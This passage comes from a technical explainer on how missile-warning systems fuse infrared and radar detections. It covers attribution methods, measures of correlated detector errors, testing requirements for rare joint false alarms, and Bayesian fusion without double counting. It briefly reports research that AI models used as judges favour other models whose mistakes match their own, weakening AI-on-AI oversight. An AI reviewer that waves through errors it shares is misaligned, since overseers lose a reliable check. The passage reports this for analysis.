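It is positive when the two sensors together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate contributions, and negative when their contributions overlap. The table uses a threshold of 0.8 for each sensor's separate score. The fused score is 0.99 in every row.

| Infrared alone | Radar alone | Shapley values (infrared, radar) | Joint effect | Sensors that report an attack alone |
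|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.93, 0.05 | 0.08 | Infrared only |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.49, 0.49 | 0.90 | Neither |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49, 0.49 | −0.90 | Both |

The joint effect distinguishes the last two rows only if the display keeps the effect's sign. Hasić and colleagues convert their results to percentages using absolute values, which they acknowledge hides the signs.

A high joint score can be correct even when each sensor alone scores only 0.05. A faint plume and a faint echo on the same path could well be a real missile. Combining weak evidence is one of the main reasons to build a joint model, but the joint score is still only one judgement.

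The shares also depend on the scale used to calculate them. Hasić and colleagues work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. In the infrared-dominated case, radar's share of the rise is 5 percent when calculated from the scores and 17 percent when calculated from their log-odds. A rule that radar must contribute at least 10 percent would therefore confirm the attack if the shares were calculated from log-odds, but not if they were calculated from the scores.

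### What other methods measure

The most direct method is to remove an input and measure how much accuracy falls. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, point out that this is difficult in a trained model because the inputs have become entangled. They instead replace one input in each test case with the same input from another, randomly chosen case. The perceptual score is the resulting drop in accuracy, divided by either the model's original accuracy or the difference between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. They found that newer, more accurate systems for answering questions about images relied less on the images than older ones did.

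Suppose a test set contains 10 launches and 990 harmless events, and each sensor reads every event correctly. If a model reports a launch only when both sensors detect one, shuffling the radar records across events makes it miss 9.9 of the 10 launches on average. If a model reports a launch when either sensor detects one, the same shuffle makes it raise 9.9 false alarms on average. Accuracy falls by 0.99 percentage points in both cases, so the two models get the same perceptual score for radar, even though only the first follows the two-sensor rule.

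*SHAPE* (2022) identifies another weakness. Some shuffled records come from a case in the same category and others from a case in a different category, and their opposing effects on accuracy can cancel out.

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) object to measuring reliance by accuracy, because a model can rely heavily on an input and still be wrong. Deleting an input can also mislead when the model is right. If a warning model uses radar data to decide that nothing is happening, it would probably reach the same conclusion without the data, so deleting them would make radar look irrelevant. Parcalabescu and Frank also note that two earlier studies disagreed about whether image-and-text models rely more on images or on text.

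Their alternative uses the model's output to estimate a Shapley value for each small piece of the input, then adds up the absolute values for each input type. In the simulated launch described earlier, the infrared record has 18 readings and the radar record has 60. Those 78 readings have about 3 × 10²³ possible combinations, and the method would sample 157 of them.

Absolute values show whether the model used a reading, regardless of whether it raised or lowered the score. But suppose each infrared reading adds 0.05 to the score, while half the radar readings add 0.005 and half subtract 0.005. Radar's net contribution is zero, yet MM-SHAP gives it 25 percent of the total. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) warns that an input with many pieces can be over-represented when absolute values are summed, and also reports the average per piece. Using that average would lower radar's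 share to 9 percent, which is still above its net contribution of zero.

Information theory offers a different kind of measure. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) describes how to divide what two inputs reveal about the truth into four parts: redundancy, which both inputs contain; two unique parts, one for each input; and synergy, which appears only when both are present. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) gives the equations that connect them. With R for redundancy, U for unique information and S for synergy,

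information from infrared alone = R + U_I

information from radar alone = R + U_R

information from both = R + U_I + U_R + S.

If half the test events are launches, learning whether an event was a launch provides one bit of information. When each sensor alone can tell whether an event is a launch, R is one bit and the other parts are zero. When only the combination of readings reveals a launch, S is one bit and neither sensor alone provides any information. The two-sensor rule needs redundancy because each sensor should be able to identify an attack alone.

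These quantities describe the data, though, not how a particular model uses them. In the earlier example of modality imbalance, either sensor could separate every launch from every harmless event, so the data were fully redundant, yet the trained model still followed infrared when the two sensors disagreed. The method is also hard to apply to a single warning. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the parts for a single case and describes that problem as still open.

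### How reliable the scores are

Hasić and colleagues tested whether attribution methods identify the right input by building classifiers that they knew relied on a particular input. Each example paired a picture of a coloured digit with a text record containing an unrelated number. They trained one classifier to name the digit, so it had to use the picture, and another to name the number, so it had to use the text. The table shows the percentage of 100 test cases per classifier in which each method identified the dominant input, averaged over three runs.

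| Method | Classifier that relied on the picture | Classifier that relied on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, from the output's sensitivity to each input value | 94.3 | 12.0 |
| KernelSHAP, an estimate of Shapley values | 99.7 | 40.0 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0 | 97.0 |
| InterSHAP, which separates the joint effect | 100 | 100 |
| Hasić and colleagues' own method | 100 | 100 |

MM-SHAP scored close to 0 on one classifier and 100 on the text classifier, as a method that always named the text would have. A test on the text classifier alone would have made it look excellent. Both methods with perfect scores separate the joint effect, but the test was easy because each classifier needed only one input. It didn't show whether these methods can recognise when two inputs each support the same answer.

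Hasić and colleagues' method also takes 45 to 71 seconds per case on one graphics processor, because it searches for small changes to the inputs that would reverse the prediction. A raid of 100 missiles would take more than an hour to process on one processor. They recommend the method mainly for offline checks, and engineers could audit a warning model that way.

A stable method should not change the radar's contribution when only the other sensor's data change. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, tested this on a car system that combines a camera with radar. They replaced one sensor's data with data from an unrelated scene and compared the other sensor's contribution to the output before and after. With SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, the correlation between the two was only 0.69 for the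 camera and 0.67 for the radar.

Their own method had a correlation of 1.00. It records how each unit of the network behaved with both sensors' data, freezes that behaviour, and runs each sensor's data through the frozen network separately. The perfect stability comes partly from this design, because the frozen network stays the same after the swap. Some of the output belongs to neither sensor, and attention-based networks produce joint terms that the method cannot fully assign to one of them.

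Attribution can credit a sensor that supplied no data. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, trained models to predict whether patients with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly tests from the complete records of 307 patients and calculated how much credit the models gave to the hidden tests. The hidden tests received an average of 12 to 23 percent of the total credit across five ways of handling missing data, and 28 to 45 percent when all four were hidden. In a warning system, such an error could credit radar with part of a score while the missile was still below the radar's horizon.

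The result can also depend on the baseline the engineers choose. When Kamalov filled gaps with average values and used the same averages as the baseline, the false credit was exactly zero. With a sample of real patients as the baseline, it was 17.8 percent for the same model and gap-filling method.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can be zero for an input that matters to a prediction and nonzero for one that does not. The proof does not establish how often this happens in practice.

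### Whether each sensor would have reported an attack alone

The two-sensor rule doesn't depend on how much each sensor contributed. It depends on whether each would have crossed its threshold without the other:

infrared score from infrared data alone ≥ infrared threshold, and

radar score from radar data alone ≥ radar threshold.

This resembles the information a Shapley calculation starts from, since v(I) and v(R) are scores for one sensor alone. But most joint models expect two inputs, so software has to substitute something for the missing one. Kumar and colleagues describe the choice of substitute as a catch-22.

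One option is to fill the radar input with data typical of events with similar infrared records. As with the reconstructed radar data described earlier, the "infrared alone" score then includes support from radar data that no radar recorded for that event. The other option is to use radar data from randomly chosen events. Most of those would show an empty sky, and the training data may not have included a bright plume with an empty radar record. The score would then reflect how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs.

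As in the earlier example of a missing radar reading, the choice of replacement value can put the score above or below the threshold even when the infrared data stay the same.

Park and colleagues' frozen network avoids filling the gap with another event's data, but it doesn't show what the original network would do with only one sensor's data. Suppose a unit in the network adds an infrared value, a radar value and −3, and passes on the total only if it is positive. If both values are 2, the unit passes on 1. Their method keeps the unit switched on and credits 2 to each sensor. But with only the radar data, the total would be −1 and the unit would pass on nothing.

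A score from radar alone is meaningful only if developers trained the model to work on radar alone and measured its errors in that condition. Paek and Kong did the training part for cars, using every combination of their three sensors. *MultiModN* (2023) describes a network that processes its inputs one after another and can skip any of them, so it can make a prediction from a single input. Networks that merge their inputs in parallel cannot naturally do this.

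If the joint model can reliably detect missiles from each sensor's data alone, it contains a separate detector for each sensor. The crew can then read both results directly and doesn't need attribution. As explained earlier, though, joint training can still leave the two detectors' errors related.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a test much closer to the two-sensor rule. One detector processes each frame using only camera images, and another uses only laser ranging. Software then sorts every real object into one of four groups: found by both detectors, only the camera detector, only the laser detector, or neither. Because the test starts from real objects, it measures missed detections but not false alarms. Testers of a warning system would also have to sort harmless events in the same way, because the rule is mainly meant to prevent false alarms.

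### What a watch officer would see

An officer who sees only the fused score can't distinguish the three cases in the Shapley table, because all three score 0.99. Showing the Shapley values as well would reveal which case rests on infrared, but it might make the officer more confident in the case where neither sensor reports an attack. Showing a separate verdict from each sensor would distinguish all three.

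Attribution also can't replace checking the sensors' own data, as officers did in June 1980. A display of each sensor's contribution would come from the same software as the fused score, so a fault there could make both wrong. If simulated data reached both inputs, as could have happened in 1979, the display would probably show the two sensors strongly agreeing.

A language model can explain the score in words, but it may not mention missing inputs. Kamalov had four language models write 51,200 short reports for doctors from prompts that included the prediction and each medical test's calculated contribution to it. When the prompt didn't name the missing tests, the three open-weight models, whose parameters are public, mentioned that a test was missing in only 48 percent of cases. Naming the missing tests raised this to 88 percent.

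The models did worse at judging whether a missing test would change the prediction, which an officer waiting for radar data would want to know. They were right in only 27 to 41 percent of cases. When software checked each claim against the prediction model and sent errors back for correction, accuracy rose to 69 percent for the open-weight models and 99.9 percent for the fourth, commercial model.

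Reports written to a template did better than prose reports in one respect. When all the tests were present, 3 percent of the prose reports still described one as missing, and none of the template reports did. A warning display with a fixed line for each sensor should avoid some of these errors, especially if ordinary software fills in the lines.

Kamalov measured what the reports contained, not what doctors did after reading them, so the study can't show whether separate verdicts would help a crew make better decisions. Automation bias is a reason to expect that a single confident number would discourage checking, but officers could also learn to glance at two verdicts without questioning either. Asking crews which display they prefer would not settle the question. In an intensive-care study that Kamalov cites, clinicians preferred written explanations that contained unsupported statements.

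A better test would give trained crews the three cases from the table in different formats: the fused score alone, the score with each sensor's contribution, and two separate verdicts. Researchers could count how often each group confirmed an attack that only one sensor, or neither, had reported. The test would also need to include real attacks that one sensor had missed, because otherwise a display that made crews reject every doubtful warning would score well.

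## Measuring whether two detectors fail together

When each sensor has its own detector, engineers can run both detectors on the same harmless events and count how often both raise a false alarm. The same two detectors can look almost independent or almost identical, depending on which of the usual methods engineers use to summarise the counts.

### One test, several answers

Suppose testers run an infrared detector and a radar detector on 10,000 cases with no attack. Each detector raises 100 false alarms, and they both do so in 10 cases.

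| | Radar false alarm | No radar report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared false alarm | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| No infrared report | 90 | 9,810 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If the errors were independent, the radar detector would raise a false alarm in 1 percent of the infrared detector's 100 false alarms, or one case. It does so in ten, so joint false alarms are ten times as common as they would be under independence.

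*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten statistics that measure how much the errors of classifiers in a group differ. The next table gives five of them for the test, along with the chance that one detector raises a false alarm given that the other has.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Result if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | (10 × 9,810 − 90 × 90) / (100 × 9,900) | 0.09 | 0 |
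| Yule's Q | (10 × 9,810 − 90 × 90) / (10 × 9,810 + 90 × 90) | 0.85 | 0 |
| Disagreement | (90 + 90) / 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.0198 |
| Generalised diversity | 1 − 10/100 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Double-fault rate | 10 / 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of a second false alarm, given the first | 10 / 100 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation and Yule's Q both run from −1 to 1, and both are 0 for independent errors. Yet on the same four counts, the detectors look almost unrelated by correlation and nearly identical by Q. As calculated earlier, a correlation r means little without the false-alarm rate p. Dividing the earlier formula for joint false alarms by p gives p + r(1 − p), the chance that one detector raises a false alarm once the other has. Here it is 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99, or about 0.10, which is ten times p. Despite this increase, disagreement barely changes, and generalised diversity is 0.90, which looks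 excellent because the maximum is 1.

The double-fault rate on harmless events is how often the two-sensor rule would falsely confirm an attack, but it doesn't show whether the second sensor helps. Two detectors that each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 cases, always together, would also have a double-fault rate of 0.001, yet either one could be switched off without loss. The conditional chance in the last row does show whether the second sensor helps. At 10 percent, the radar check removes 90 of the infrared detector's 100 false alarms, whereas an independent check would remove 99.

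Testers also have to analyze false alarms and missed attacks separately. Suppose they add 10,000 simulated attacks, and each detector misses 500 of them, but no attack is missed by both. Over all 20,000 cases each detector errs 600 times, so independent errors would coincide about 18 times. They coincide 10 times, and the correlation is about −0.01. The pooled figure makes the detectors look slightly better than independent, even though their false alarms still coincide ten times as often as independent false alarms would.

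As calculated earlier, correlated errors make false confirmations more common but unconfirmed attacks slightly rarer. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives a measured example from security software, in which two steps each fail about 5 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 0.25 percent of the time and at least one would fail 9.75 percent of the time. Because the failures are correlated, those rates are 1.67 percent and 8.33 percent.

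The mix of test cases also affects these measures. Suppose the testers add 90,000 quiet nights on which neither detector reports anything. The double-fault rate drops to 0.0001, which looks like a tenfold improvement. But independence now predicts only 0.1 joint false alarms, so the ten that occurred are 100 times the predicted number, which looks like a tenfold deterioration. The conditional chance is still 10 percent. It is the safest of these figures to generalize from one test to another, although it also changes if different kinds of event cause the false alarms.

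### Correcting agreement for accuracy

The simplest comparison of two detectors is raw agreement, the share of cases on which they are both right or both wrong. In the test above, it is 98.2 percent. Two detectors with the same accuracy whose errors were independent would agree on 98.02 percent of cases, because both are nearly always right.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, removed this effect with a measure they call error consistency. If the two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

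c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and with c_obs for the observed agreement, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare people who rate the same material. It gives 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for two models that make errors on exactly the same cases. In the example, κ is (0.982 − 0.9802) / 0.0198, or 0.09. This equals the correlation because the two detectors have the same error rate, so it looks just as harmless.

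Geirhos and colleagues used the measure on 16 image classifiers and on people who looked at the same pictures. The classifiers made mistakes on the same pictures more consistently than people did. The highest value, 0.793, came from two networks of different design, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. In an experiment with misleading textures, the average was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between one of the networks and a person. All the networks had learned from the same photographs, which may explain much of their similarity.

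Error consistency cannot be measured without errors, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it only for systems that are neither perfect nor guessing. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the measure is too noisy to distinguish between models, though the gap between people and machines is probably real. The paper recommends bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test cases, recalculating the measure on each, and reporting the spread. The estimate in the worked example is also imprecise, since ten joint false alarms out of 100 are compatible with a true conditional chance of anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent.

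### Diversity scores are poor evidence of protection

People who build teams of classifiers have long hoped that diversity scores would predict how well a team performs. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested this by comparing their ten diversity measures with how much a majority vote improved on the best single classifier.

Kuncheva and Whitaker simulated teams whose members were equally accurate and equally dependent on each other. Every measure ranked these teams almost perfectly, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. When they listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers could each get 18 of 30 cases right, without requiring equal dependence, the correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.74. In one of these teams the members' errors were negatively correlated on average, which should be ideal, yet the majority vote was right on only 17 cases. On real breast-cancer data, with 14,700 teams of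 three classifiers, the correlations for majority voting were between 0.17 and 0.38, and they concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value there.

In a similar study, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only the double-fault rate and a measure of how difficulty varies between cases correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of combined classifiers. They thought this unsurprising because both measures are indirectly connected to that accuracy. With two detectors under an AND rule, the connection is direct because the double-fault rate on harmless events is the false-confirmation rate. A contractor could not use any of the other scores to prove that two detectors protect against false alarms.

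Even the right measure can look reassuring if it is presented carelessly. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) defines the coverage of error as 1 minus the average, across images, of the share of outputs that every detector gets wrong. With one verdict per case, the worked example scores 0.999, while independent detectors would score 0.9999. The scores look similar, but the detectors in the example fail together ten times as often as independent detectors would.

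### Separately trained models often make the same mistakes

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, asked whether networks for self-driving cars could be tested as independent parts. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and varied what each pair shared. With the same training data, the correlation between the networks' errors was 0.71. Different designs and starting weights hardly changed it. Separate training data lowered it to 0.58, and each network was then wrong about 10 percent of the time. For these values, the formula above gives a probability of about 62 percent that one network is wrong when the other is.

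They also added a training penalty for shared errors. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A heavy penalty lowered the correlation to just below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91 percent to about 72 percent.

These networks were small by today's standards, but much larger models behave similarly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, the average was 42 percent, compared with 12.7 percent if the wrong answers were picked at random. Across 71 models on the other, it was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer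 more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

This measure doesn't carry over directly to missile warning. Two detectors that can only report "launch" or "no launch" always agree when both are wrong, so they would score 100 percent whatever their errors had in common. The more relevant result is how often both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which extends error consistency to include the probabilities each model assigns to the answers. For plain yes-or-no verdicts, the extended measure reduces to error consistency. They divided 130 language models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different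 developers. Similarity beyond chance rose strongly with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the effect remained after correcting for accuracy. If a military used one model to review another's verdicts, the reviewer would probably accept mistakes it would have made itself.

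*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, but some of it could also come from weaker models outvoting the best one, which would happen even if their errors were unrelated.

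Language models learn from overlapping text and are given the same questions, whereas a radar detector and an infrared detector have different inputs and could also have separate training data. The evidence from language models is therefore a good reason not to count two companies' models as independent when both use data from the same sensor, but it is much weaker evidence that detectors using different sensors would fail together.

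### Tests across different sensors

Self-driving car engineers have relied on independence between sensors for years. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes one subsystem with cameras and another with radar and laser ranging. It treats their failures as independent, so if each fails with probability p, both fail with probability p². *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) requires only approximate independence and argues for it from physics. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects affect radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and laser ranging, but it is likely to make a camera miss an object, while it may make the laser detect one that isn't there. This is another reason to count false alarms and misses separately.

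The argument is sensible for errors that begin in the scene in front of the car, but heat can also disturb the sensors themselves. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites work on calibration that drifts with temperature in laser sensors and car radars, so one hot day could degrade both. It also notes that researchers have studied radar faults much less than faults in other sensors.

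Measurements of whether different sensors fail together are harder to find than arguments about it. Gottschalk and colleagues ran a small test in which five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as if through five sensors. The different views lowered the average correlation between the networks' errors to 0.24, from 0.58 for networks with the same kind of input. The networks were wrong about a quarter of the time, so a correlation of 0.24 makes joint errors only 1.7 times as common as chance. At one false alarm in 1,000 events, the same correlation would make them about 240 times as common. The correlation may not stay the same as errors become rarer, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings don't directly apply to sensors as different as cameras and radar.

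*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, described earlier, also uses each object's attributes to explain why camera and laser detectors disagreed. Most evaluations instead measure how accuracy varies with an outside condition such as weather or distance. Testers of warning detectors could follow the paper by recording what each harmless event was, such as a sunlit cloud, falling debris, or a research rocket. A single average could hide the type of event that is hard for both sensors, as the theory of difficulty predicts.

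Testers would first have to decide when a false plume and a radar report count as one event, since the plume and the radar data that should contradict it are about ten minutes apart. If they accept any radar report within an hour, they will count coincidences that the live system would never match, but too narrow a window may miss joint false alarms that it would match. The test should use the same matching rule as the live system.

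### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose both detectors run on n harmless events and never raise a false alarm together. If the true rate of joint false alarms is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) for small q. That chance falls to 5 percent when nq = ln 20, or about 3, so testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that joint false alarms happen less than once in a million events takes about three million representative events with no joint false alarms. For 99.99 percent confidence, it takes about nine million. If one joint false alarm occurs, the requirement at 95 percent rises to about 4.7 million.

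Gottschalk and colleagues explain that independence would reduce the testing needed. If two independent detectors each have a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000, their joint rate is below one in a million, and testing each to the required confidence takes about 3,700 clean cases. But the engineers then have to prove independence. To keep the joint rate near one in a million, the correlation has to be no larger than about 0.001. The uncertainty in a measured correlation is roughly 2/√n, so measuring it to within 0.001 takes about four million cases. This approximation is crude when errors are so rare, but a direct count also requires millions of cases, because three million would produce only about three joint false alarms by chance. Proving independence therefore takes as much data as testing the joint rate directly.

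For self-driving cars, Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that a direct safety test would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled video frames and cost more than a trillion euros. In missile warning, by contrast, the events themselves are scarce. By Hart and Goldwater's figures, American command posts held about 1,600 conferences to evaluate detections in 1979. At that rate, collecting three million events would take more than 1,800 years. Ten years without a joint false alarm would only bound the rate of such alarms at about one in 5,400 events, or roughly one false confirmation every three years.

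Testers can reduce the work by starting from one sensor's errors. If the infrared detector raises a false alarm on one event in 1,000, the radar detector must also raise one on no more than one in 1,000 of those events. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 3,000 infrared false alarms with no radar false alarm among them. They could find these by running the current infrared detector on archived satellite recordings, and would need radar records for only those 3,000 events. The archive would still have to cover about three million events, so this method would not shorten the wait for data.

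A long service record is no substitute for measuring whether the detectors fail together. Fifty years without a false confirmation would still be consistent with a true rate of about one every 17 years. The record also applies only to the software in use during those years. A retrained detector may fail on different events, so some of the evidence has to be collected again after each release.

### Whether simulation can supply the trials

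A simulator can quickly produce three million harmless events, which no archive can do. Gottschalk and colleagues consider simulated data promising for testing cars. They suggest using a second network to make simulated images look more realistic, but note that simulators still contain too few kinds of object and too little variety in the surroundings.

The difficulty for missile warning is the word "representative". The joint false-alarm rate is a sum over types of event,

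q = f₁·j₁ + f₂·j₂ + …,

where f is how often a type occurs and j is the chance that it fools both detectors. Simulation can estimate j. If 10,000 simulated re-entries of rocket bodies produced one joint false alarm, and real records showed that one harmless event in 50 was a re-entry, this type would add about two joint false alarms per million events. The frequencies have to come from real records, because a simulator returns whatever mix its designers put in.

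The sum also leaves out any type that nobody thought to simulate. The coasting rocket in the earlier example would have been such a type. Suppose analysts check ten years of real events, about 16,000, and every one belongs to a type on their list. By the 3/n rule, unlisted types could still make up one event in 5,400. If those events fooled both detectors half the time, they would add about 90 joint false alarms per million events, and further simulation of the listed types would not lower that figure.

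A test is also much less useful if its data come from the simulator used to train the detectors, because mistakes the detectors learned from that simulator would count as correct answers. A different team should build the test simulator and check that each detector raises false alarms about as often on simulated events as on recorded ones. The simulated data should also pass through the computers and software that the live system uses, or the test will miss faults like the one in the 1980 multiplexer.

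Simulation is better at finding joint failures than at ruling them out. One physically realistic simulated event that fools both detectors is enough to show engineers a weakness they can repair. But three million simulated events without a joint failure are weaker evidence than they appear, because the simulator's designers may also have overlooked the events most likely to fool both detectors.

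## Combining two verdicts without double counting

When the satellite and radar detectors both report an attack, a person or a program still has to estimate how likely an attack is. The main risk is double counting, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source, and so becoming overconfident.

### What the second report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest to use with odds. After both detectors have reported,

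odds of attack = prior odds × L_S × L_R,

where the prior odds are the odds before either sensor reported anything. L_S and L_R are likelihood ratios, which measure how many times likelier a report is during an attack than during a harmless event:

L_S = P(satellites report | attack) / P(satellites report | no attack)

L_R = P(radar reports | satellites report, attack) / P(radar reports | satellites report, no attack).

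The radar's ratio depends on how the radar behaves once the satellites have already reported, so any dependence between the two sensors enters there.

Suppose the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000,000, and each detector always reports a real attack but raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000. Each report is then 1,000 times more likely in an attack than in a harmless event. After the satellite report alone, the odds are 1 to 1,000. The table shows the odds after a matching radar report as well.

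| Radar's false alarms | Chance of a radar false alarm after a satellite false alarm | Factor for the radar report | Final odds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the satellites' | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Partly dependent | 10% | 10 | 1 to 100 |
| A copy of the satellites' | 100% | 1 | 1 to 1,000 |

The officer sees the same two reports in every row, but the probability of an attack is about 50 percent in the top row and 1 percent in the middle row.

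Dependence between missed attacks matters much less. If each detector catches 95 percent of attacks, the radar will report 95 to 100 percent of the attacks that the satellites report, depending on how much their misses overlap. The dependence therefore changes the odds of an attack by about 5 percent at most.

Partial dependence between false alarms only slightly weakens the evidence against an attack when the radar detects nothing. If the radar misses 5 percent of attacks whatever the satellites report, the lack of a radar detection after a satellite report divides the odds of an attack by about 20 when false alarms are independent and by 18 in the partly dependent case. A dependent radar is therefore much more useful for casting doubt on a satellite warning than for confirming one.

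The odds of attack depend on the prior odds as well as on the detector's score. If engineers trained the detector on equal numbers of launches and harmless events, a well-calibrated score of 0.999 means that the data are 999 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event. If the prior odds of attack are 1 to 1,000,000, the odds given the data are about 1 to 1,000.

People can double count the prior too. Suppose an intelligence report should raise the odds of an attack tenfold. If the satellite team and the radar team each raise their estimates because of it, and the commander then applies it again, the report raises the odds a thousandfold. To avoid this, the teams could pass on likelihood ratios based only on their own sensor's data, and the commander could apply the intelligence once.

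### Evidence that is partly shared

Statisticians have a formula for evidence between full independence and exact copies. As Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, report it, k sources whose errors have correlation ρ are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, two sources are worth about 1.8.

This formula assumes normally distributed errors with a common variance, and it is badly wrong for rare false alarms. At one false alarm in 1,000 events, a correlation of 0.1 means the second report multiplies the odds by about 10, instead of by 1,000 as it would if the reports were independent. Evidence adds on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 10 is a third of a factor of 1,000, so the two reports are worth only 1.33 independent ones. Using the formula's 1.8 would give odds of about 1 to 3.5 instead of about 1 to 100.

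Shao and colleagues also tested whether language models double count. In their invented cases, two sources each sent three reports, and each report was right 65 percent of the time. They could calculate the exact answer because they had chosen how dependent the reports were. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports when the correlation between them was 0, 1.70 when it was 0.3, 1.27 when it was 0.6, and 1 when they were copies.

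Four models then received an instruction to count each source only once. When the reports were in fact independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their estimates moved further from the correct answer. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse at low dependence and better at high dependence. Counting each source once is exactly right only when the reports are copies. The prompt also stated how dependent the reports were, which is information a warning system would lack.

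Avoiding double counting matters for tools like the Defense Innovation Unit's planned threat engine, where a written intelligence report might summarise a radar track that is also in the sensor feed. The software would need to determine how much of the report is new.

### Weighting verdicts by reliability

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best way to combine yes-or-no verdicts from detectors whose decisions are independent. Their rule applies Bayes' rule on a logarithmic scale. If detector i catches a share D_i of attacks and raises a false alarm on a share F_i of harmless events, the total is

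T = log(prior odds) + w₁ + w₂,

where w_i = log(D_i / F_i) if the detector reports an attack, and w_i = log((1 − D_i) / (1 − F_i)) if it does not. The system declares an attack when T passes a threshold, which depends on how costly a false alarm is compared with a missed attack. More reliable detectors get larger weights.

Suppose the infrared detector catches 99 percent of attacks with one false alarm in 10,000 events, and the radar detector catches 95 percent with one false alarm in 1,000. The table shows the totals converted back to odds, assuming independence, for a quiet day and a severe crisis.

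| Which detectors report an attack | Prior odds 1 to 1,000,000 | Prior odds 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 to 1 | 94,000 to 1 |
| Infrared only | 1 to 2,000 | 5 to 1 |
| Radar only | 1 to 105,000 | 1 to 11 |
| Neither | 1 to 2 billion | 1 to 200,000 |

If the threshold is even odds, the system declares an attack on the quiet day only when both detectors find one. In the crisis it declares an attack on infrared alone, even though the radar has found nothing. This is correct Bayesian reasoning if the prior and the error rates are right, but it means the radar can't block a warning when a false alarm would be most dangerous. An AND rule requires both detections whatever the prior. But it ignores differences in reliability, so a poor radar detector can block a warning from an excellent infrared one.

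With two equally reliable detectors, a report from either one alone gives the same total, so any threshold that responds to the reports at all turns the weighted rule into either AND or OR. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) found in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* that with three or more sensors, combining verdicts alone could outperform the most reliable single sensor. When each sensor also sent a few bits about the quality of its verdict, performance came close to that of a system with all the raw data. A warning system that passes on scores as well as verdicts might therefore recover much of the information that late fusion discards.

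Chair and Varshney's rule depends on assumptions that engineers have to check. According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), it is optimal only for fixed detectors with conditionally independent verdicts and known error rates, and it can use only the information left in the verdicts. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that the error rates are not always available. It estimates them by counting how often each detector's verdict differs from the combined verdict of all the others. With only two detectors, each would be checked against the other alone, so a false alarm raised by both would count as a correct detection for each.

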